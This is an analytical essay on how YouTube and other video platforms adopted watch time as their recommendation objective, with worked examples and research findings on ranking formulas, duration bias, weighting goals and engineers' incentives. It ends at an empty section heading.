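In a fuller explanation published on 6 September 2012, YouTube (2012) wrote that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier, and that it meant more engaged audiences for creators and more opportunities for YouTube's partners to earn money. The new system favoured suggestions that would increase a viewer's time on YouTube, both on the next video and over "successive views thereafter". YouTube warned that creators would therefore gain nothing by shortening their videos to get a higher completion rate, and that padding a video could backfire if people got bored and left.

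In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared the change to shopping for a camera. A salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but it would be more useful to know how much customers liked the camera afterwards. The comparison makes watch time sound like a better measure of satisfaction than it is, because customers who say they like a camera are giving an opinion, whereas YouTube was recording behaviour. Watch time is more like how long people used the camera, which could also depend on how complicated it was.

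### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, the YouTube executive Shishir Mehrotra set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples* describes the figure as largely arbitrary, chosen because it was simple and inspiring. (OKRs, or "objectives and key results", are a way of setting measurable goals.) Mehrotra made the goal sound less daunting by pointing out that it was under 20% of the time people spent watching television.

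YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day was probably closer to a sevenfold increase than the tenfold one Shortform describes. YouTube's own figure from September 2012 was more than 4 billion hours a month, or at least 133 million a day. By July 2015, daily viewing had passed 500 million hours, an unnamed source told Business Insider. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow announced in 2017 that YouTube had met the goal the year before. A billion hours a day was about eight minutes for every person alive at the time.

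Smartphones and faster internet connections also spread during those years, so the new recommender was not the only possible cause. The goal gave YouTube's staff a common target, but reaching it didn't prove that YouTube served viewers better.

### Better videos or more revenue?

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations for YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time. One is that YouTube wanted to help viewers, because clicks rewarded misleading titles and watch time exposed them. The other is that YouTube wanted revenue, because longer sessions leave room for more ads. Gamba and colleagues point out that both can be true.

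The viewer-quality explanation accounts for why YouTube accepted a 20% fall in the number outsiders judged it by. It also fits the losses, which fell on videos people clicked on and then abandoned. But it doesn't explain why YouTube wanted longer sessions overall, since someone who finds the right video straight away and then leaves has been well served.

Revenue explains the interest in whole sessions and total hours much better. YouTube's September post noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and concluded that "we've got a lot of growing to do". Business Insider explained that the more time people spent on YouTube, the more ads they would see and the more money the company would make. The venture capitalist John Doerr, who wrote about the billion-hour goal in a book, told ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that the goal was "not revenues,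 not ads". YouTube did express the goal in hours. But Doerr also described YouTube as unprofitable when it began, and an unprofitable company could sensibly build an audience first and earn more from it later.

Platforms also had a practical reason to pursue watch time, since viewing times are much more plentiful than ratings. Gamba and colleagues note that researchers had already shown how useful such behavioural data could be for inferring preferences.

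None of this shows which reason mattered most to the people who made the decision, but the two reasons lead to different rankings. In the dripping tap example, a recommender designed only to help the viewer would not favour the 11-minute video over the equally good 4-minute one. A recommender designed to increase session length would favour the longer video, unless the shorter one led to more viewing afterwards. YouTube chose the second objective in 2012, even if its designers sincerely believed that it would make viewers happier.

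### YouTube looks for other measures

By 2019, YouTube had added two internal measures of success, according to unnamed sources quoted in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but the company hadn't decided how to calculate it. Unlike the first measure, which rewards any additional time, quality watch time is useful only if it treats some time as worth less.

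The change followed several scandals and an advertiser boycott that began in March 2017. YouTube declined to discuss the new measures, but a spokeswoman said its recommender had focused on satisfaction since 2016, using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Bergen and Shaw warned that less clear-cut measures could slow ad revenue growth.

They also reported a problem with relying on viewers' opinions. According to the researcher Becca Lewis, Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. People who choose such a channel tend to approve of it. YouTube's later measure, valued watchtime (time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars), could have the same weakness.

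### Do satisfied viewers bring in more money in the long run?

Platforms often argue that they don't have to choose between viewers' interests and revenue. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* recounts Doerr's description of "a virtuous cycle" in which satisfied viewers watch for longer, which attracts more advertising and more creators, who can then make more videos that people enjoy.

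YouTube says that when it made salacious and tabloid-style videos less prominent, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no such limits. It also says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, so each view of one is a lost chance to earn money.

The tabloid result supports the argument for that kind of video, but YouTube achieved it without losing watch time. A harder test would be a change that made viewers more satisfied but reduced watch time. The 2012 change doesn't meet that test either, since it reduced views but not watch time. Advertisers protect their brands, and their preferences can differ from viewers'. An advertiser might avoid a careful war report that viewers consider excellent.

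Some arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of viewers return each year, so the average viewer stays for ten years. A new ranking increases viewing and ad revenue by 20%, but some viewers come to regret the time they spend. The total revenue from a viewer is:

lifetime revenue = yearly revenue ÷ (1 − share who return each year)

The new ranking is more profitable unless the share of viewers who return falls below 88%, where the two rankings earn the same (1.2 ÷ 0.12 = 1 ÷ 0.10). If the company values next year's income 10% less than this year's, the share could fall to about 86% before the new ranking became less profitable. A company that considers only long-run revenue will therefore not protect viewers from regret unless enough of them would otherwise leave.

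Clickbait probably meets that condition, since viewers are disappointed immediately and can easily go to another site. Subscriptions help too, because a dissatisfied customer can cancel. The argument is weaker when someone enjoys each video but regrets the evening as a whole. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking, yet he still used YouTube. The argument is also weaker when the creators someone follows publish on only one platform, because leaving means losing them.

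Even if regret eventually drives people away, the company may not notice in time. In a two-week A/B test of the invented ranking, the 20% increase in viewing would be obvious within days. A fall in the yearly return rate from 90% to 88% would mean only about 9 extra departures per 10,000 viewers during the test.

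## How does a watch-time objective become a ranking?

A platform that chooses watch time as its objective still has to turn that objective into a ranking of candidate videos. Data scientists must decide how to predict the number of minutes a viewer will watch each video, and how much weight to give that prediction relative to others. Small choices at either step can move a video from last place to first.

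### How YouTube predicted minutes in 2016

YouTube's 2016 ranking model estimated the average minutes watched per impression, counting people who don't click. If 2% of the people shown a video click on it and watch for an average of 10 minutes, the video averages 0.2 minutes per impression. Most impressions lead to no watch time, the same difficulty that Tubi's engineers later faced.

YouTube used weighted logistic regression, as The Morning Paper explains. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 out of 1,000 impressions lead to a click, the odds of a click are 20/980, or about 0.02.

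In training, YouTube gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1 and each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the viewer spent watching. Suppose 20 of 1,000 impressions are clicked and each click leads to 10 minutes of watching. The clicked impressions then have a total weight of 200, and the weighted odds of a click are 200/980 = 0.204. The true average watch time per impression is 200/1,000 = 0.2 minutes, so the odds are a good estimate of expected minutes.

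Let p be the chance of a click and t the average minutes watched after a click. Then:

learned odds = t × p / (1 − p)

expected minutes = t × p

The odds overstate the expected minutes by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of impressions that lead to a click. The error is about 2% when p is 0.02, but the odds are double the expected minutes when p is 0.5. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that derives the formula, confirms this with simulated data. The estimate and the true average were both 0.058 when one impression in a thousand led to a click, but the estimate was 12.6 and the true average 6.3 when half of them did.

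Clicks that are rare on the site may be common in the training data, because engineers often discard lists on which nobody clicked. The blog post suggests reweighting the examples so that clicks are as rare as they are on the site. In a simulation with a true click rate of 1% and equal numbers of clicked and unclicked training examples, reweighting gave an estimate of 0.609, compared with a true average of 0.602.

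Short-video feeds play automatically, so they have no clicks to count. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on Kuaishou by treating a view as a "click" if it lasted longer than 60% of all views. That made 40% of the examples positive, so the click probability p was no longer small. The method's average error was more than twice that of a model that predicted viewing time directly, and inflated odds are a likely reason. Yet it put pairs of videos in the right order slightly more often, 69.4% of the time against 68.4%. Because a ranking needs only the right order, a model can be useful even when its viewing-time predictions are far off.

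### Three videos, ranked three ways

The choice of what to predict can matter much more than the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose a viewer has three candidate videos with these invented figures. The share satisfied is the percentage of people starting a video who are glad they watched it.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes if clicked | Expected minutes | Learned odds | Share satisfied | Satisfied minutes |
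|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.71 | 90% | 1.08 |
| B | 0.20 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.75 | 60% | 0.84 |
| C | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.22 | 30% | 0.60 |

Ranking the videos by clicks gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by expected minutes gives C, B, A, because the few people who click on C watch for so long. The learned odds give the same order as expected minutes, but B's lead over A shrinks from 17% to 2% because the formula overestimates A the most. If people who clicked on B watched for 6.5 minutes instead of 7, B would still have more expected minutes than A (1.3 against 1.2), but A would have higher learned odds.

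Multiplying expected minutes by the share of viewers satisfied gives satisfied minutes, and A returns to first place. This keeps watch time in the objective and penalizes videos that disappoint people, but a video with enough expected watch time can still rank above one that satisfies more of its viewers. C ranks above A whenever more than 54% of C's viewers are satisfied. If the share were 60% instead of 30%, C would score 2.0 × 0.60 = 1.2 satisfied minutes and rank above A, although 40% of its viewers would be dissatisfied, compared with 10% of A's.

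Counting satisfied minutes therefore still favours longer videos, as does YouTube's valued watchtime, which counts time spent on highly rated videos. Favouring length can be right, since 20 good minutes may be worth more to a viewer than four, but it is a mistake when the longer video gives the same help more slowly, as in the dripping tap example. Counting satisfied viewers instead would remove the advantage, with scores of 0.27 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.06 for C, but it would give an excellent documentary no more credit than an excellent joke.

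### Long videos collect minutes because they are long

Zhan and colleagues examined more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou and found that people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, Kuaishou's recommender also shifted impressions towards longer videos. This tendency, known as duration bias, can reinforce itself. The extra impressions produce more training data about long videos, so the model becomes better at predicting those than short ones. Weighted logistic regression makes the problem worse because it gives each long view more weight in training.

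According to Zhan and colleagues, a video's length affects both how long people watch it and how often it is shown. A model that predicts watch time should account for the first effect, but a video shouldn't get more impressions merely because it is long. Their correction groups the training examples by video length. A model then predicts the percentile of a viewer's watch time within the group, and the software converts that percentile to seconds for videos of that length.

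For example, suppose a viewer would reach the 80th percentile for a 30-second clip, which is 29 seconds, and the 40th percentile for a three-minute video, which is 50 seconds. Judging by the percentiles, the clip seems to suit this viewer better. But the last step converts the percentiles back to seconds, and Kuaishou's test ranked videos by seconds, so the longer video would come first. The correction makes predictions for short videos more accurate, but long videos keep their advantage under a watch-time objective.

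Kuaishou tested the correction for 24 hours, with more than 15 million people using each version. Watch time rose by 0.746% compared with a model that predicted seconds directly; a typical improvement on the platform was about 0.1%. The changes in likes, follows, shares and comments were all within the margin of error. *LabelCraft* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the method as one that reduced sharing, but the measured fall of 0.86% was within the 1.21% margin of error. Kuaishou adopted this correction for an excessive preference for long videos because it increased watch time. The test didn't measure whether the new selection suited people better.

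### One score from several predictions

By 2019, YouTube no longer ranked the videos beside the player by watch time alone. Kumthekar and colleagues describe a ranker that made engagement predictions, which covered clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction predictions, which covered likes, ratings and dismissals of unwanted suggestions.

One neural network made all these predictions. Such networks usually share their early calculations between tasks, which reduces computation but can lower accuracy when the tasks have little in common. YouTube's design contained several small sub-networks, called experts, and learned how much each prediction should draw on each expert. People tend to click on whatever is near the top of the screen, so another part of the network estimated how much a video's position had affected its clicks. The system could then leave that effect out when it scored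 new candidates.

The last step combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The paper doesn't give the exact formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to a power:

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ

When a ranking score is a weighted sum, a high prediction of minutes can make up for almost no chance of satisfaction. Multiplying the predictions makes this harder, because a prediction close to zero pulls the whole score down. Satisfied minutes are expected minutes multiplied by the share satisfied, each with a weight of 1.

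Changing one of those weights can change the winner. When 60% of C's viewers are satisfied, C beats A by 1.2 to 1.08. If the weight on satisfaction rises from 1 to 2, C's score falls to 2.0 × 0.60² = 0.72 and A wins with 1.2 × 0.90² = 0.97. The two videos tie at a weight of about 1.26. Viewing records can't be used to determine whether the weight should be above or below that, because the choice depends on how much dissatisfaction someone is willing to accept in return for more minutes watched.

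In live tests on YouTube, Kumthekar and colleagues found that a network with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. Part of the gain came from extra computing, as a conventional network of the same size raised the two measures by 0.1% and 1.89%. In a separate test, the correction for screen position raised engagement by 0.24%. Better predictions improved both watch time and ratings, but the tests compared ways of making predictions rather than ways of weighting them, so we can't tell from them how many minutes YouTube would have given up for higher ratings.

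### Weights or limits?

A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between goals. If a share is worth 50 minutes, the recommender will give up one share for any gain above 50 minutes, however few shares are left. The alternative is to set a limit:

maximise watch time, subject to shares ≥ a chosen minimum

Suppose data scientists can choose between three rankings, with these invented results per 1,000 sessions.

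| Ranking | Minutes watched | Shares | Score if a share is worth 50 minutes | Allowed if the minimum is 40 shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10,000 | 50 | 12,500 | Yes |
| Middle | 10,600 | 44 | 12,800 | Yes |
| Aggressive | 11,500 | 30 | 13,000 | No |

The weighted sum selects the aggressive ranking, and the limit selects the middle one. A weighted sum would also select the middle ranking if a share were worth between about 64 and 100 minutes. So a limit often has the same effect as some weight, although shares above the minimum don't count. People may find it easier to name the lowest number of shares they would accept than to decide how many minutes each share is worth.

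Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to short video in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*. Their main goal is to maximize watch time over a whole session while keeping shares, downloads and comments above minimum levels. One difficulty is that a system trained on the sum of watch time and shares learns little about shares, because every view produces a watch time but dozens of views may pass without a share.

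Their system first learns a strategy that optimizes only for interactions, then learns one that optimizes for watch time but stays close to the first. It therefore doesn't enforce the minimum levels directly, and engineers still have to choose how close the two strategies should be. A one-day live test compared the result with the platform's existing ranker, and the table shows three of the methods tested.

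| Method in Cai and colleagues' test | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Watch time, kept close to interactions | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The two-stage method did better than the weighted sum on all four measures, so the weighted sum produced fewer shares without producing more watch time. Comments still fell under every method, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results.

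Companies compete for attention, and an hour spent on one app can't be spent on another. That competition, more than viewers' welfare, was the reason for making watch time the main goal. A person can share videos on several apps, so Cai and colleagues thought that interactions could be "sacrificed mildly". Setting minimum levels of sharing and commenting also doesn't protect viewers who regret the time they spent watching but don't say so.

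YouTube's newer ranker also uses limits, but its primary reward is what Wu and colleagues call "user satisfaction on watches." They set minimum levels for secondary objectives, which they don't name, and the system automatically recalculates the weights to meet those levels. A change to the model's design shifted one secondary measure by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by only 1.46% after YouTube introduced the limits. Engineers could therefore improve the model with less risk of accidentally changing the balance between goals.

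The ranker scores each candidate with this formula:

score = click chance / (click chance + leaving chance) × added value of a click

The leaving chance is the probability that the viewer abandons the list on reaching that video. The added value is the predicted gain in satisfaction, now and later, if the viewer clicks rather than leaves. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of making the viewer leave, while another has a 30% chance of each, and the clicks are equally valuable. The first video scores higher because viewers who skip it usually go on to see the second. Putting it first gives a 36.4% chance of a click on either video, compared with 34% for the opposite order. Replacing the simple click rate with this fraction raised YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.66%.

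### More videos or more time?

Two measures of engagement, views and watch time, can also conflict. A session of six four-minute clips has more views than a session with one 50-minute documentary, but only about half the watch time. In *Deep Pareto Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Li and Tuzhilin (2024) studied over 26 million viewing records from Alibaba's video platform. For each person, they calculated the correlation between the number of videos viewed and the time spent per session. It averaged −0.663, so sessions with more videos tended to be shorter.

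A recommender optimized for views may therefore recommend short clickbait, while one optimized for watch time may recommend long videos that fit the viewer less well. How strongly the two goals conflicted varied with the person and the time of day. For 47% of people the correlation was above −0.5, so a single set of weights would suit some viewers much better than others.

Li and Tuzhilin designed a system that adjusts the weights to the viewer and the situation. In a live test on Alibaba's platform, it raised click-through rate by 2%, videos viewed by 5% and time spent by 7%. Since all three measures improved together, the existing ranking can't have been on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of choices where no goal can improve without another getting worse. A negative correlation in the records therefore doesn't prove that a platform has to sacrifice one goal for another,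 although it will have to choose once the easy improvements run out.

### Which signals deserve the most weight?

Employees usually choose weights from live tests, surveys and their own judgement. Documents leaked from TikTok describe a weighted sum of the chances of a like, a comment and a play, plus expected playing time. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite this formula and ask what the weights should depend on. They consider three properties of each behaviour:

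- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the behaviour is for a video that the viewer would value on reflection than for one they would value less.
- *Noise* is the random error in predicting the behaviour, which tends to be larger when there are few past examples.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a creator to produce the behaviour artificially.

In their model, two creators compete for the top place on one viewer's list. The best weight for the viewer follows a simple rule, apart from scaling:

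weight = value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose that likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.30, while minutes watched have 0.3 and 0.05. The rule gives 2 for likes and 6 for minutes, so minutes should get three-quarters of the total weight, even though likes are twice as faithful. Plentiful data are therefore a reason to favor watch time, though perhaps a temporary one. If better data reduced the variance for likes to 0.05, likes should get two-thirds of the weight.

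Milli and colleagues tested the rule on the 2017 links in a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as a sign of true value and judged the other reactions by their correlation with it. They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. Rankings whose weights allowed for noise yielded more of this value than rankings that used weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights. They also contained less misinformation and more links to reputable sites, although the rule was not designed to do either.

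The comparison was a recalculation from old records, and no one saw the new rankings. It also depends on the assumption that people love what they value. A viewer might press "love" on a flattering falsehood, or be glad to have seen a sad report without loving it. Someone has to define value before the rule can be used to decide how to combine signals.

### Creators respond to the weights

Once creators learn what a ranker rewards, they have a reason to produce it, whether that is a clickbait title or a padded video. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its internal research found that the heavy weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

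Facebook changed its weights again in 2018 to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned the company that the change was helping divisive posts spread, which encouraged people to make more of them. According to leaked documents that Milli and colleagues quote, political parties in the EU felt that the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook and led them towards more extreme policies. The parties may have preferred to blame an algorithm for their tone, but their accounts suggest that weights can affect what people publish as well as who sees it.

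In Milli and colleagues' model, manipulation harms creators but not viewers. The two creators make the same effort to attract reactions, so the ranking stays the same, but either would lose out by stopping. Creators as a group are therefore better off when the heaviest weights are on behaviours that are hard to fake. The best weights for the viewer don't depend on how easily behaviours can be faked.

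That last result holds only because the model assumes that a creator's effort doesn't change how good the content is. A creator who stretches a four-minute explanation to 11 minutes makes it worse for everyone who watches. When creators pad videos or deliberately provoke viewers, viewers also benefit from weights that are hard to exploit. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such responses by creators are difficult to measure. A/B tests help little, because creators make the same video for every group of viewers.

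### What rankers optimise now

Newer software has changed how recommenders make predictions more than what they predict. In *Beyond a Scalar*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe watch time as the primary engagement signal in short-video feeds, where autoplay makes clicks almost meaningless. They are concerned that most rankers receive only one predicted number for each video. A predicted watch time of 30 seconds for a one-minute video could mean that nearly everyone leaves halfway through, or that half the viewers finish it and the other half leave at once.

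Their system instead estimates the chances that a viewer will leave before 30% of the video has played, stop somewhere in the middle, finish, or watch for more than 110% of its length. On three public datasets, its watch-time predictions had 1.9% to 8.5% less error than the best of nine other methods. A platform could use the same estimates to favour videos that people finish, without rebuilding the model. But the data don't show whether someone replayed a video on purpose or put the phone down while it looped.

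*FlowTime* (2026), a project partly funded by Kuaishou, uses a generative model for the same task. The model allows for a person's watch times falling into several clusters, such as quick exits and complete views, rather than spreading around one average. This gives a better estimate of watch time, which is still the target.

Generative recommenders produce the suggestions themselves, as YouTube's language model does, but someone still has to define which suggestions are good. Liu and colleagues note that some of these systems choose among generated candidates with a reward model, a second model that learns to score them, in this case by watch time. *OneBar* (2026), which concerns search suggestions in shopping-video feeds, reports that many generative systems train reward models on records of past behaviour, with relevance, clicks or purchases as the goal. It warns that such models remain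 tied to that data. A generative recommender with this kind of reward model can therefore inherit the faults of older rankers, including any preference for long videos.

*Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether and when a viewer will act during a video. The ranker scores a video higher if it predicts a late like, on the theory that early likes are often indiscriminate and late ones follow real attention. In month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users in each group, this change raised watch time by 0.13% and the interaction rate by 3.5%. These results mostly measure how much viewers watched and tapped, rather than how much they appreciated the videos.

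Bai and colleagues automate an earlier step, the choice of what a ranker should learn from each view. They point out that watching 15 seconds of a one-minute video doesn't necessarily show more interest than spending 10 seconds replaying a five-second one. Their software therefore learns its own measure of a good view by testing which measure leads to the best results for the platform. Those results are watch time, positive feedback such as likes, and the variety of the list, which is used as a proxy for the chance that people return. They tested the method only on stored data. With this method, engineers don't need to write rules for interpreting a view, but the platform still decides what counts as success.

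## What are the data scientists trying to achieve?

The data scientists who turn watch time into a ranking have aims of their own. They want a target they can measure quickly, a model that predicts it better than the last one, and a live test that confirms the gain. They also want their team to get credit for the launch. Some want to publish the method, and many care about the viewers. A change that helps the team can also help the company and viewers, but it can be bad for them too.

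*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that the people who define a recommender's metrics have considerable influence over what it does. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) draws on case studies to describe how they usually exercise that influence. A team identifies an outcome it cares about, turns the outcome into a metric, and uses the metric to adjust the ranking. The metric has to represent the outcome and be practical for the team to use every day.

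### A target that moves within days

An engineer wants to know within a week or two whether a change has worked. The number of viewers this takes depends on how much the measure varies from person to person. A common rule of thumb for A/B tests is:

people needed in each group = 16 × variance / (difference to detect)²

Suppose, with invented figures, that people watch for an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of 0.2%, or 0.08 minutes, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs 16 × 40² / 0.08² = 4 million viewers in each group.

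Suppose the team wants to detect a 0.2% increase in the average star rating, from 4 to 4.008, with a standard deviation of one star. The team would need only 250,000 ratings per group, because ratings vary less. But if one viewer in 500 answers a survey during the test, it would need 125 million viewers per group to get that many ratings. Few companies have that many viewers, and those that do also need them for other tests.

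Watch time appeals to data scientists because they can measure it quickly, regardless of how well it tracks satisfaction. This preference can also put their aims in conflict with the company's long-run revenue, since a subscriber's decision to leave next spring is as hard to detect this month as a viewer's regret.

Data scientists can also come to pursue better prediction for its own sake. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), which summarizes lessons from the travel site Booking.com, warns that a model's performance is not the same as the performance of the business. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily serve viewers well either, because accuracy also improves when viewers become more predictable, for example because their feeds have narrowed to what they always watch.

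### Credit, pay and publication

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff. Senior staff also have a stake in the share price. According to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026), a lawyer told jurors at a trial in February 2026 that YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow's pay had risen with the share price. In *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, Ruwitch (2026) reported that a former Meta engineer described similar pressure there, testifying that the company's culture put user numbers before child safety.

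Owning shares gives staff a reason to care about the whole company, but this can conflict with improving their own team's metric, which they have reason to do when they get credit for launches. In the YouTube test that ignored what viewers might do elsewhere on the site, satisfaction rose on the page where a video plays but fell across the platform, so a team judged only on that page could have reported a success.

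Researchers who want to publish face different limits. Mancino and colleagues note that live tests remain largely closed to academics, so most of them work with stored data. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys research on lists that reflect the full range of a person's interests, roughly in proportion. Someone would choose this goal for the viewer's sake, yet 88% of the studies used stored data, 8% included studies with people, and only one paper reported a live experiment. The survey concludes that researchers know little about how calibration affects what people prefer and do.

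Interviews suggest that builders and users of recommenders can disagree even when the builders mean well. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who build recommenders for Chinese apps that sell meals, travel and other local services, and 20 people who use them. The builders had worked on privacy and trustworthiness, but users thought their efforts fell short. Both groups cared about fairness but understood it differently. Chen and colleagues attribute the tensions partly to differences in power, objectives and ways of evaluating the system. Ten practitioners in one industry can't represent video engineers, but video engineers and viewers also judge the same feed by different evidence, since engineers look at dashboard metrics and viewers draw on their own experience of watching.

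Goodrow described this gap on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that YouTube began surveying people after they watched videos because people can regret what they watch, as he once regretted watching a late-night film on television. Yet when Fridman asked how he would know whether the recommender had succeeded, Goodrow said the simplest indicator was that the viewer came back on another day. "People don't come back to things that they don't find value in," he said, which overlooks habits that people would like to break.

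### How Goodrow won the argument for watch time

Goodrow described YouTube's 2012 switch in *Stretch*, a chapter he wrote with Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, for John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. When he arrived in February 2011, YouTube had about 800 employees and hundreds of objectives each quarter. A team of ten might list 30 or 40 and complete fewer than half. Meanwhile, the engineer Jim McFadden was building a system for suggesting the next video, which was expected to increase views. Goodrow began to doubt that YouTube should be trying to increase views.

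In September 2011 he emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". The proposal would lower view counts, which both creators and viewers followed. It would also reduce revenue, at least at first, because YouTube showed ads only before videos started, and fewer starts meant fewer ads. Colleagues from Google Search objected on principle, since their product was supposed to send people to the right page and off the site as fast as possible.

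To win them over, Goodrow invented a viewer who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. The Search engineers wanted to put the short video first, and Goodrow wanted the long one. He argued that YouTube's job was "to keep people engaged and hanging out with us". He wrote that viewers are happier "by definition" watching seven minutes, or even two, of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

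Goodrow had made the case extreme on purpose, and he accepted that someone who wanted only the instructions would pick the short video. But if more minutes mean more happiness "by definition", no viewer can be worse off for having watched longer, and that is a claim that would have to be tested. In later statements, Goodrow put the viewer first. In the 2017 Google post he presented watch time as a better way to tell whether someone had enjoyed a video, and in court he said that YouTube wanted people to find what they wanted "as quickly as possible".

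The argument took six months. Goodrow's position did not fully match the interests of either the company or the viewer, because he was asking the company to give up revenue in the short term and the viewer with the bow tie to wait. He offered his colleagues a single number that he believed would eventually serve both.

### One name beside one goal

After YouTube adopted the goal of a billion hours a day, Goodrow's name appeared next to it at every weekly staff meeting, with a green, yellow or red bar for progress. He told his manager he would resign from Google if the company missed the deadline. He checked the watch-time graph every day for more than three years, even on holiday and when ill.

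By 2016 Goodrow's engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and they found about 150 that year. If each had added 0.2% and the gains had compounded, watch time would have risen by about 35%, since 1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35. Goodrow says YouTube needed nearly all of them to meet its target. An engineer whose idea would make viewers happier but leave watch time unchanged had little to contribute to that target.

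Wojcicki supported the goal but had doubts. She called it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and feared that it could do harm if nobody managed it properly. She also saw a commercial weakness, because YouTube was increasing total watch time mostly by getting each viewer to watch more. The company's research suggested that it had more room to grow by finding new viewers, whom advertisers also wanted, than by "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

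### Which changes survive?

Before a change to a recommender counts towards a team's goal, it usually has to show a gain on stored data, pass an A/B test and get through a launch review. The table follows four proposed changes, whose effects are invented. At present, 90% of viewers return each year. The last column uses the earlier formula for lifetime revenue and assumes that ad revenue rises and falls with watch time.

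| Proposed change | Accuracy on stored data | Watch time in a two-week test | Share of viewers who return each year | Lifetime revenue per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions for familiar channels | +1.0% | +0.2% | 90% | +0.2% |
| More unfamiliar topics | −0.5% | −0.1% | 90.5% | +5.2% |
| Fewer lurid thumbnails | +0.1% | −0.5% | 90.5% | +4.7% |
| More cliffhangers | +0.4% | +0.6% | 89.5% | −4.2% |

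The team would drop the unfamiliar topics after the test on stored data, drop the thumbnail change after the A/B test, and launch the other two. The cliffhangers would look like its best work of the quarter, although they drive viewers away and cost the company money. This can happen even if nobody is careless or cynical, because the data for the last two columns doesn't exist yet when the team makes its decisions.

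Some changes are never considered because data scientists find many of their ideas in the logs, which don't record that a viewer closed the app annoyed with themselves. Data scientists can also lose information they once had. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, PPC Land reports, so viewers lost one way to register disapproval.

### Why gains on stored data often vanish

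Data scientists use stored data to screen ideas before testing them live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes evaluation as a funnel, in which estimates that need few resources eliminate most ideas and only a few reach a live experiment. Live tests can require millions of people and take weeks, and may give those people worse service in the meantime.

The filter rejects some good ideas and passes some bad ones. A good idea can fail because the logs only record how people responded to what the old recommender showed. Suppose the old system suggested video A to ten people and all of them watched it. A new system would suggest B to the same ten people, six of whom would have preferred it. A test against the logs would count all ten of the new suggestions as wrong.

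A bad idea can also pass a test, sometimes for mundane reasons. When engineers at LinkedIn rebuilt the ranking of its feed, they scored the same sessions with the live software and with the software that uses stored data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that this comparison uncovered numerous bugs in the live version, and that fixing them narrowed the gap between the two sets of scores. The engineers also warn against testing on a sample that leaves out many of the posts people ignored, because this makes the test easier and raises the model's score without improving the feed.

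Changing the objective also makes models harder to compare. Engineers can compare the errors of two models that predict the same thing, but if an engineer redefines a good view, the old and new models predict different things. A lower error then shows that the new target is easier to predict, which doesn't make it a better target.

Companies can learn which measures computed from stored data to trust. On the shopping site OTTO, Wilm and Normann found a new measure that predicted how often a click led to a purchase. Multiplying it by a standard accuracy measure gave a good proxy for units sold. A video platform could likewise look for measures that predict watch time or survey answers, and its stored-data tests would then favour whichever of the two it had picked.

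### What a two-week test misses

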